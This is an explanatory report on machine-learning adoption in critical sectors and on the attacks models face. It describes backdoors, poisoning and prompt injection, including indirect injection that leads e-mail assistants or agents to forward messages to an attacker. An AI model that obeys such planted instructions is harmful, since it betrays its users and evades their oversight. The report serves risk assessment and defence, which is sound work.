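# Machine learning in mission-critical fields: adoption, attacks on models, and how engineers weigh the risk

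## What mission-critical machine learning is and how it can be attacked

Machine learning (ML) is a way of making software from past cases instead of rules written by engineers. Engineers collect cases with known answers, choose a general form of calculation, and let a training procedure adjust its numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match those answers. The result is called a model. Banks use models to score card payments for fraud, hospitals use them to read scans, and the operators of power grids and waterworks use them to forecast demand and spot faults. Models also have a weakness that ordinary software lacks. Someone who understands how a model was trained can sometimes deliberately make it fail, without stealing a password or finding a bug. An organisation that builds a model into an essential service therefore has to ask how the service would withstand such an attack and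 recover from it.

A function is mission-critical if its failure stops an organisation from delivering its essential service. It is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Chlorine dosing at a waterworks is both, because too little chlorine or far too much makes the water unsafe and forces the utility to stop supplying it. Authorising card payments is only mission-critical. When it fails, customers cannot pay and the bank loses money, but nobody is directly hurt.

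The term "safety-critical" refers to the consequences of a failure, whatever its cause. Some researchers use "safety" more narrowly. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, use it only for benign failures and use "security" for failures caused by an attacker. The pumps, sensors and controllers at the waterworks are operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. A wrong output most easily causes a physical event in OT.

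### What the model is allowed to do

The harm from a wrong output depends heavily on how the output is used. Suppose a model at the waterworks estimates how much chlorine the incoming water needs. The software can inform the operator, who sees the estimate on a screen beside the sensor readings and decides the dose. It can recommend a dose for the operator to approve or reject. Or it can act alone and set the pump directly.

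A model with the same accuracy can do more or less harm depending on how much people rely on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model makes 10,000 estimates a year and gets ten dangerously wrong. An operator who works from the sensors and only glances at the estimate might follow one of the ten. An operator whose job is to approve proposals might accept five, after months in which nearly all were fine. If the model acts alone, all ten reach the pump, and each does damage until somebody notices.

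Human approval is probably a weaker safeguard than it appears. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites research suggesting that software engineers who rely too much on AI coding assistants may produce less secure code. Attacks weaken the safeguard further because, while accidental errors are rare and scattered, an attacker can reuse an input that works and choose errors that will look plausible to the person approving them. Letting a system act without approval can still be the right choice, for example when it must disconnect a faulty power line before a person could respond.

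### Six attacks

An ML-specific attack exploits what a model has learned or how it learns. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) locate the ML-specific attack surface in the training data, the learned parameters and the inputs that arrive during use. Organisations that run models also face traditional attacks on network endpoints, operating systems and user credentials. A firewall, which helps against some traditional attacks, does little about a payment record that is valid in the database but misclassified by the model.

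The NIST taxonomy (AI 100-2, current edition March 2025) excludes attacks handled by traditional cybersecurity and classifies ML-specific attacks partly by what the attacker is trying to damage. An attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs that suit the attacker. An attack on availability denies other people timely and reliable service. An attack on confidentiality leaks information about the model or its training data; Vassilev and colleagues call this category "privacy", as is usual in the field. For generative models, which produce text or images, they add misuse, where a user gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

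| Attack | What the attacker must reach | What it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs to the finished model | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Training data or labels | Availability if the model gets worse everywhere, integrity if it fails on chosen cases |
| Backdoor | Training data (or the training code), and later the input that carries the pattern | Mainly integrity |
| Model stealing | Queries to the model | Confidentiality of the model |
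| Membership inference | Queries to the model | Confidentiality of the training data |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads: the user's own prompt, or a document, web page or e-mail | Any of the three |

The notation used by Grosse and colleagues helps distinguish evasion from poisoning. Training takes examples X with labels Y and finds parameters ω such that f(X, ω) matches Y. Evasion alters a new input so that the trained model gives a wrong output, without changing ω. Poisoning alters X or Y before training, so that training produces a different ω and the model misbehaves.

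Researchers call an input altered for evasion an adversarial example. With images, the alteration can be too small for a person to see. With text and malware, the attacker faces more constraints, because an altered sentence has to keep its meaning and an altered malicious program still has to run.

The simplest form of poisoning is to flip labels, such as marking fraud as legitimate. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues used a cleverer method, writing spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate e-mail. A filter trained on this spam flagged more legitimate mail as spam, which could harm availability by making the filter useless. Poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases is harder to spot because it barely changes average performance. The attacker does not always need to control the labels. Security companies may take in suspicious files from outsiders and label them with anti-virus signatures,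 so an attacker can get a file into the training set by submitting it. In OT, retraining often creates the opportunity for poisoning. Operators retrain an attack detector on recent plant data because sensor signals drift, and an attacker who imitates corrupted sensors during that period can train the detector to accept a later attack as normal.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model misbehave only when a chosen pattern is present. In 2017 Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. It still classified images without the patch correctly, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor. Definitions of a backdoor vary. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO by Brink, van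 Stijn and colleagues, describes a backdoor as code added to the model, while the NIST taxonomy lists both poisoned data and tampering with the training code as routes to a backdoor.

Model stealing, which NIST calls model extraction, means copying a model's behaviour by querying it and training another model on its answers. This harms the owner's intellectual property, but attackers often want the copy so that they can study it at leisure and prepare evasion attacks.

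Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. A simple version by Yeom and colleagues works because training lowers a model's error on the records it trains on. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is below a threshold. If a model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

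Prompt injection applies to language models, which generate text in response to a prompt. The attacker places instructions in material that the model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. This works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. In direct injection the attacker is the user, while in indirect injection the attacker plants the text in a web page or an e-mail, and the user is often the victim. An injected instruction can make a model distort a summary (integrity), perform a long, pointless task before every answer (availability), or, in an e-mail assistant, forward messages to the attacker (confidentiality). The danger is greater with agents, which are programs that let a language model call tools and act on the results. If no human has to approve an agent's actions, the model acts alone and can carry out a planted instruction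 unchecked.

### Why accuracy on ordinary data says little about attacks

Researchers demonstrated evasion against linear spam filters in 2004, about a decade before the well-known results on neural networks. A linear model is still the easiest place to see how it works. Suppose a bank scores each card payment with

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b

and blocks any payment that scores above zero. The x's are 100 features of the payment, such as the amount, the hour and the distance from the last purchase, standardised so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every weight w is either +0.1 or −0.1, and b is a constant.

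A fraudster who knows the weights can change every feature by 0.1, a tenth of its usual spread, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so a hundred changes lower it by 1.0. If the features instead move up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the score (its standard deviation) is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1.

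If the features vary independently, the scores of ordinary payments have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, so a shift of 1.0 moves the payment's score by one standard deviation. The fraudster achieves this while hardly changing any single feature. A fraudulent payment that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2 and goes through. Random changes of the same size would lower the score by at least 0.8 only if 90 or more of the 100 went in the right direction. If each direction is equally likely, the probability of that is less than 1 in 10¹⁶.

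Clean accuracy, a model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with, does not show how vulnerable the model is to attack. A test on a million past payments contains many random variations but practically no case in which all 100 features shift in the wrong direction together. In *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) likewise criticize accuracy and AUC, a standard measure of how well scores separate two classes, for describing performance on the test data but not under attack.

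Two models can have the same clean accuracy even though an attack can shift one model's score ten times as far as the other's. Compare the bank's model with one that puts a weight of 1 on a single feature and 0 on the other 99. Their scores have the same spread, and their accuracy could well be the same, but moving every feature by 0.1 shifts the single-feature model's score by at most 0.1. In general, if the attacker can move each feature by ε, the worst shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 10 for the bank's model and 1 for the single-feature model. The typical random shift is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and that square root is 1 for both models.

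The single-feature model is more vulnerable, however, to a fraudster who can change only one feature but can change it by a full standard deviation. That change shifts its score by 1.0 and the score of the bank's model by only 0.1. Robustness is how far a model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs or training data are disturbed, and it has no single value because it depends on which disturbances one allows.

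The linear example differs from real attacks in several ways. A real fraudster cannot set all 100 features, because some, such as the age of the account and the cardholder's history, are beyond their control. If they control only 20, the worst shift falls to 0.2. The value of one feature also limits the values others can take. Vassilev and colleagues report that evasion methods from continuous domains such as images do not transfer easily to network security, because they tend to produce examples that no real traffic could match.

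How well this arithmetic works also depends on the type of model. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so adding up separate effects gives a good estimate only near the original input. Attackers therefore recompute the best direction after each small step. In a model built from decision trees, the score moves in jumps, and a small change may do nothing until it crosses a cut-off. Another proposed explanation for evasion is that models rely on features that predict well but do not correspond to anything people perceive. The arithmetic has no direct bearing on poisoning or membership inference.

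### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

The fraudster in the example had to know the sign of every weight. Engineers can judge whether that is realistic by using a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. One threat model for the bank describes a thief who wants payments on stolen cards to go through, can choose the amount, the shop and the time, and sees only whether each payment succeeds. Another describes a contractor who wants a certain group of accounts never to trigger an alert and can edit the training labels. A model that resists the thief may still be vulnerable to the contractor.

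White-box access means the attacker knows the model, including its training data and architecture. Black-box access means the attacker can only query it. Grey-box access covers everything in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

Most outsiders do not have white-box access to a model, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, testing with it shows how a system performs in the worst case and helps evaluate defences. Such testing includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must beat. One defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. As Brink and colleagues point out, nobody can know in advance every adversarial example a model will face, so good results against the attacks used in training do not show how the model will perform against an attacker who knows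 about the training and tries a different attack.

Attackers with only black-box access can still steal or imitate a model. If the bank's system returned the score itself and accepted any combination of features, an attacker could recover the whole linear model with 101 queries. The first would score a baseline payment, and each of the other 100 would raise a single feature by 1. The difference from the baseline score is that feature's weight. The attacker would then have white-box access to the model. More complicated models are harder to copy. Jagielski and colleagues found that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive (NP-hard), so attackers generally settle for a substitute that imitates the target. A substitute may be enough, because adversarial examples prepared on one model can transfer to another.

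Attackers can also search for an adversarial example by querying the target directly. Vassilev and colleagues say recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Sending that many requests to a public web interface costs almost nothing, but trying that many payments on a stolen card would probably get the card cancelled long before the search ended.

### Robust models and resilient services

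People who drink tap water or pay by card depend on a whole service, and the model is one part of it. Resilience is how well the whole service withstands an attack, keeps working at an acceptable level and recovers. One definition in the NIST glossary describes it as an information system's ability to keep operating under adverse conditions, "even if in a degraded or debilitated state", and to recover "in a time frame consistent with mission needs". Eigner and colleagues merge several NIST definitions and include preparation before an attack, such as contingency planning.

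The phrase about mission needs matters because some services can tolerate a longer delay than others. A waterworks with several hours of treated water in its tanks can take an hour to switch to manual dosing without interrupting supply, while a bank that takes an hour to restore card payments has already failed its customers.

A service can be fairly resilient even if it relies on a fragile model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake web pages that trick people into giving up passwords. The detector combines several models that examine the image of a page, and it sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. These changes were enough to make the detector uncertain, but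 the pages then went to a person instead of passing automatically as harmless. Pages that the detector misclassifies with high confidence never reach an analyst, so the count of 100 excludes them.

Conversely, a dosing model could resist every known form of evasion and still leave a town without water if its server failed and nobody on shift remembered how to dose by hand. The fallback is the manual or conventional procedure staff use when a model is wrong, or when they distrust it or switch it off.

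A fallback is only useful if someone knows when to start it, and the model's inputs may not reveal an attack. Tramèr showed that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. For the waterworks, a separate chlorine sensor downstream of the pump is probably a better alarm than another model used to check the inputs. The first model should neither read nor control that sensor.

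## Which sectors rely on machine learning, and for which decisions

Most surveys of adoption record whether an organisation uses "AI", but not whether a model informs, recommends or acts alone. Some count older statistical formulas as AI, as well as machine learning. The results depend heavily on the wording, so figures for health care can differ widely without contradicting each other. In a comparison of US figures, the vendor IntuitionLabs cites a government estimate that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. It also cites an analysis of another year of the same survey programme, in which only 18.7% of hospitals had adopted any AI across five operational workflows. A survey of physicians in early 2026 produced a figure of 81%, which includes doctors who were merely aware of AI in their practice.

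Counting organisations also doesn't show how much each one depends on its models. A hospital that uses one model to fill appointment slots counts the same as a hospital that uses dozens to monitor its patients. Alongside a count, readers therefore need a description of at least one actual decision that covers what the model contributes, who could gain from corrupting the model, and what fails if the output is wrong.

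### Hospitals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale, many of which are only software. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 entries as of September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA last updated the list on 4 September, and its most recent authorisation dates from 29 June.

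Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the entries, or 76%, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154 and neurology with 76. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common application was taking measurements from medical images, although its share had recently fallen. A July 2026 study, described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, also found that growth was concentrated in specialties that work with images. Many specialties that treat large numbers of patients barely appear on the list. It is therefore a poor guide to what happens on a ward, though it shows reasonably well where manufacturers have built models for reading scans.

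The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* does not measure how much AI is used, because authorisation only lets a manufacturer sell a device, and some authorised devices may have no users. The list also misses AI that hospitals do use. The FDA finds entries by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries of its decisions, so it can overlook a device whose summary does not mention AI, and it leaves out newly authorised devices until their summaries appear. The agency also regulates only some health-care AI as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) points out, so a program that helps to prepare bills may affect a hospital's income every day without needing to be on the list.

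Inclusion on the list is a weak indication of how much testing a device has had. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Mesko notes that this requires no new clinical trial. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which is meant for high-risk devices.

Mesko also reports that no device on the list uses generative AI or a large language model. Hospitals can still face prompt injection, because language models have entered them through the electronic health record. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* that 31.5% of 2,174 US hospitals had generative AI integrated into the record system in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

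The best evidence on hospital use is a government-funded survey. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The question covered machine learning "or other predictive models" built into the health record or launched from it, so some of these hospitals may be using only a conventional risk formula. The survey went to the chief executive of every US hospital, usually for the head of IT to complete, and 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals responded. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for the types of hospital less likely to respond.

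The analysis also excluded hospitals that skipped the question or did not know the answer, about 170 of the 2,253 that responded. If none of those hospitals used predictive AI, the share using it would drop to about 66% (ignoring the weights), a difference about as large as one year's growth.

Among hospitals that used predictive AI, about nine in ten used it to predict how inpatients would fare. Fewer than half, or roughly a third of all hospitals, used it to recommend treatments. Use grew fastest in office work. The share of users applying it to billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year, and the share applying it to scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. Growth in overall use can therefore come partly from tasks such as billing, where a failure would delay an invoice.

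Adoption also depends on who supplies the software. Chang and colleagues found predictive AI in 90% of hospitals that used the leading vendor's record system and in 50% of the others. It was also in 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger group and 37% of independent ones. Four-fifths of hospitals using predictive AI got at least some models from the developer of their record system. This saves small hospitals from building their own, but someone who poisoned a widely used model at the vendor could affect many hospitals at once. Most hospitals using predictive AI evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy (82%) and bias (74%), but such checks could miss a backdoor.

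Hospitals use machine learning to help decide which patient on a ward a doctor should see next. A model turns vital signs and laboratory results into a risk score, and a nurse or doctor decides how to respond. A deteriorating patient may wait if the score is too low, and staff may start ignoring real alarms if too many are false. The most plausible attacker is probably an extortionist who has already broken into the hospital's network and threatens to suppress alerts or flood the ward with false ones. Thieves have a more obvious reason to attack billing, where a corrupted model could change a payment.

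### Banks and other financial firms

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. The figure was 75% in the 2024 survey, which covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed between the surveys, so the eleven-point difference is not a clean measure of growth. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire and describe those firms, not the whole sector.

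In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 55% of the AI uses that firms reported involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms rated 62% of their uses as low materiality, meaning they mattered little to the business, and 16% as high materiality.

In 2026, Legal 500 reported that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, and that 2% (two of 105 firms) had agents with broad autonomy. This figure is not comparable with the 2% from 2024, which was a share of AI uses rather than of firms. It also does not show how much banks automate, because an ordinary fraud model that declines a card payment may well do so without human review, but it is not an agent in the sense used for language models.

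According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), most AI agents recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

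IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. All but one of the banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, and 76% expected to make such decisions autonomously at scale by 2031. SAS and Microsoft both sell software for this work, which is a reason to be wary of the figures. The results suggest bolder plans than the British survey did, but the two do not directly conflict, because the British survey covered a different group of firms and asked about near-term plans. Banks could be cautious about agents now and still expect to automate credit decisions within five years. The FT Longitude survey also found that 42% had no defined "kill switch" for a model that exceeded its limits, a result that is perhaps more credible because it is less flattering.

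Financial firms use much of their AI for back-office work. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that four of the industry's five most common uses were back-office functions. Process automation was the most common at 79%, followed by data visualisation at 75%, and these figures include pilots as well as finished systems. In the British survey, operations and IT made up about 31% of deployments. A bank that reports using AI may therefore be using it only for low-stakes tasks such as making charts.

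Lewis Silkin reports that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those rated highly material. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the highly material systems. Firms understood the systems they bought less well than their own, with 77% relying on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house and 24% for those they bought. The three largest cloud providers accounted for 79% of the cloud provider relationships that firms reported. A failure at one supplier could therefore interrupt services at several banks, even if the banks' own models are good.

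The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists better fraud detection among the benefits to consumers. When a customer taps a card, the bank has to approve or decline the payment almost at once. A model that scores the payment can trigger a refusal by itself, and staff may review the case later or not at all. A thief with a stolen card gains from a wrong approval, while a large number of wrong refusals stops customers from paying.

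### Power, water and industry

Nobody seems to have produced a count for operational technology comparable to the hospital survey. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes closest, by mapping where models fit in a plant. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries. The map uses the Purdue model, a standard way of arranging a plant's equipment in layers, from the sensors that touch the physical process up to the office network. The last column of the table below is an interpretation, based on whether a model informs, recommends or acts alone.

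| Plant level | Equipment | Examples of AI use in the guidance | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models or to identify significant deviations | Source of data |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate one process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state | Can act alone |
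| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators | Informs |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that manage the site and store its operating history | Predicting maintenance needs and supporting operators' decisions | Informs or recommends |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language models and agents for workflows; analysis of plant and IT data, including threat detection | Mostly informs, but an agent may act |

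Predictive models typically belong at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may process data exported from the plant. The table combines "established and potential" uses, so it does not show how many plants use any of them. But CISA notes that machine learning and statistical modelling have been part of infrastructure engineering for many years.

The effect of an attack depends partly on the level it targets. False readings from a level 0 sensor can mislead models at every level above it. A model inside a level 1 controller has the most direct physical effect, because the controller can act before an operator sees anything. At level 2, the main danger is that an operator never receives an alert. A corrupted maintenance model at level 3 does harm more slowly, perhaps by making a worn pump look healthy until it breaks. Prompt injection is a risk for the language models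 at levels 4 and 5. If data only flows out of the plant, a planted instruction cannot reach a valve directly, but it might still lead an engineer to change a setting.

Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that early adopters are putting AI into the control loop, the cycle in which a system measures a physical process and adjusts it. He says some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms and for mining. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for operational technology (OT), and he sees many plants. His account is useful for understanding the direction of adoption, but he gives no numbers, so it does not establish how common the practice is.

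Great Britain's electricity system operator began working in 2021 with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit, on models that use satellite images to predict solar output over the next few hours. The operator needs such forecasts to decide how much spare generation to keep ready. Engineers can compare each forecast with other forecasts and with the measured state of the grid. A saboteur, or a trader who had bet on the price of electricity, could gain from making a forecast wrong. If the forecast is much too high on a cloudy afternoon, the operator may hold too little in reserve and have to buy power in a hurry. If other things went wrong too, it might have to cut off some customers.

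Nuclear operators have started with uses away from the reactor. In November 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric announced a generative AI tool to help staff at the Diablo Canyon plant in California search its enormous store of documents. The tool is for business use and does not operate the plant. For uses closer to the equipment, the evidence is mostly from trials and research. In 2023 the UK's nuclear regulator ran a pilot exercise to explore how it might assess AI for checking the condition of structures and for guiding robots in confined spaces. *Resilient Machine Learning* (Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on machine learning in the nuclear industry, including how an adversary could threaten it. The methods covered in such a review may not be in use at any power station.

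### Cyber defence

Security teams use models to recognise malicious files, notice unusual network traffic and sort through more alerts than people could read. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* gives the most recent figures, which come from a 2026 survey by Bridewell, a seller of cyber-security services. The market research firm Censuswide questioned 600 security professionals at organisations that provide critical national infrastructure, including energy, water, rail, aviation, finance and central government. Of these organisations, 36% used AI to automate incident response, and 35% used it to support threat hunting, which means searching for intruders who have not yet set off an alarm.

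Bridewell has a commercial interest in the subject, and its chief technology officer argues in the same article that organisations not using AI are falling behind attackers. The figures are also hard to interpret, because "automating incident response" could mean that a model summarises an alert for an analyst or that it disconnects a computer from the network. The difference matters a good deal if the computer belongs to a railway signalling centre.

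The survey could also understate how much these organisations depend on learned models. Malware classifiers and spam filters usually come built into other products, so buyers may not think of them as AI. A respondent who answers "no" to a question about automating response may still have a laptop on which a model checks every new file. The 36% is therefore best read as a rough measure of the newer, more visible uses.

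Banks are using language models to search for weaknesses in their own systems. On 2 September 2026 the FCA published a review of firms that use, test or prepare for the most capable models, and the Bank of England published a companion article. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, firms said that the value they got depended less on the model than on its "harness", meaning the tools, data, controls and working procedures around it. This suggests that two firms with the same model could end up with very different defences. The finding is qualitative and comes from discussions with firms, so it doesn't show how widely the models have been adopted.

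A malware detector decides whether a file can run. It often blocks or quarantines the file without waiting for an analyst, because the delay would give malware time to spread. Attackers gain from evading the detector, and they can practise repeatedly if it is part of a product anyone can buy. Cyber defence is unusual because its models routinely process files made by attackers, whereas a hospital model may never receive an input from one. A missed file can cause an outage in the service the detector protects, as can a false alarm that removes a program the service needs.

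### Transport

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of a safety-critical model acting alone. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week across six US metropolitan areas. Unlike most adoption counts, this company-reported figure measures how often people depend on the system, but it does not measure how safe the rides are.

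When an object appears in the road ahead, a self-driving car's software has to classify it as a child, a plastic bag or a shadow, and then brake, steer or carry on. Remote staff can advise a car that is stuck, but they cannot make this decision in time. An attacker might want cars to stop for nothing, which would block traffic, or not to stop at all. A wrong output can kill a person. It can also halt the service, because cars across the fleet run much the same software, and an operator that finds a dangerous flaw in one may have to withdraw them all.

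Aviation has moved much more slowly. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its second round of guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. The guidance applies to models that engineers train before use and then hold fixed, not to models that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap the same year that makes a similar distinction between learned and learning systems, and favours starting with low-risk uses. Both documents discuss how regulators could eventually approve learned components, but neither permits installing one in an airliner, so they are not evidence of use.

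Aviation probably differs from road transport partly because of what regulators expect to see before approval. Aviation engineers normally trace each requirement through the design to a test, but a model's parameters do not correspond to individual requirements. A system that warns a pilot about a nearby aircraft is also easier to introduce than one that changes course, since the crew remains the fallback and can check the warning by looking out of the window or consulting another instrument.

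### Armed forces

Defence ministries do not publish adoption surveys like those covering banks and hospitals, so the evidence comes from systems that officials have chosen to acknowledge. In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped identify targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria earlier that month. She said that a person checked the result at every step involving AI. The algorithms came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by analysing drone video.

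The Israeli military acknowledged in November 2023 that it was using a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to help produce targets quickly. It has said that human analysts must examine the system's recommendations. Both armed forces thus say that people decide whether to act on what a model recommends. These accounts come from the users themselves, and outsiders have little means of checking how long each review takes or how often an analyst rejects a suggestion. If the system produces targets faster than people can examine them properly, human approval may be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

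In military targeting, the typical decision is whether to treat an object in an image as a possible target. A model marks an object it classifies as a rocket launcher, and an analyst compares the mark with other intelligence. The opposing force gains if it can hide a real launcher or make a dummy look convincing, and armies used camouflage and decoys for this long before machine learning. If the model and the analyst are both wrong, the strike may kill civilians, or the launcher may survive and fire.

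### The sectors compared

The figures in the table below count different things (hospitals, firms, survey responses and taxi rides), so they cannot be used to rank the sectors. None shows what share of a sector's essential decisions depends on a model. The models' roles are easier to compare. In these examples, models act alone where a person would be too slow, when a card payment is waiting, a file is about to run or a car has to brake. High stakes alone do not keep a human in the decision. A wrong output from a taxi's model can be as deadly as one from a hospital ward's alert model, but on the ward a nurse has time to look at the patient.

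| Sector | Best available evidence of use | One decision | Model's role | Who could gain from corrupting it | What fails if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Chang and colleagues: 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024 | Which inpatient to see next | Informs | An extortionist inside the network | A deteriorating patient waits |
| Finance | Legal 500: 86% of 196 UK firms used AI in the 2026 survey | Whether to approve a card payment | Can act alone | A thief with a stolen card | Fraud succeeds, or customers cannot pay |
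| Energy, water and industry | CISA: examples by plant level, with no count | How much spare generation to hold | Informs | A saboteur or an electricity trader | The grid runs short of reserve |
| Cyber defence | Computer Weekly: 36% automated incident response with AI (vendor-funded survey, 600 respondents, 2026) | Whether to let a file run | Often acts alone | The author of the malware | Malware spreads, or a needed program stops |
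| Road transport | Waymo's own figure: more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 | Whether to brake for an object | Acts alone | A saboteur, or someone who wants to block traffic | People are hurt, or the fleet stops |
| Aviation | Regulators' guidance and roadmaps, with no count | Whether to warn a pilot of nearby traffic | Informs | A saboteur | The crew misses a hazard or reacts to a false one |
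| Armed forces | Official acknowledgements by the US and Israel, with no count | Whether to put an object forward as a target | Recommends | The opposing force | A strike hits civilians or misses its target |

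## How large the benefits are in trials and operating records

An organisation can adopt a model without knowing whether it improves the service. Measuring the benefit requires comparing results with and without the model, and even a large benefit is weak evidence if the comparison is poor. The table ranks four designs for this comparison from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What it compares | What else could explain the difference | Examples |
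|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Groups formed by chance, only one of which gets the model | Luck, which matters less as the groups grow | Breast screening in Sweden |
| Matched comparison | Users and non-users of the model in similar conditions | Differences that the matching missed | Driverless taxis |
| Before-and-after figures | The same service before and after it adopted the model | Anything else that changed in the meantime | Cheque fraud in the US, solar forecasts in Great Britain |
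| Company claim | A company's own results against a baseline it chose | The choice of baseline, and of which results to publish | Card fraud, wind power |

### Breast screening

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two methods of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, which is the standard method. In the other group, software first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

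Radiologists found 338 cancers in the software group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. In the software group, they called back 83 more women for further tests and found 76 more cancers, so the number of false alarms was nearly the same in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that the reading workload fell by 44.2%. That reduction is valuable because screening programmes are short of radiologists, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes.

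A higher detection rate would be less reassuring if single reading let more dangerous cancers through. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 82 in the software group and 93 in the control group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is worse than the old one by no more than a set margin, here 20%, and the 18% upper limit is just within it. The result is good evidence that the lighter workload did not cause a large rise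 in missed cancers, but only weak evidence that the software prevented any.

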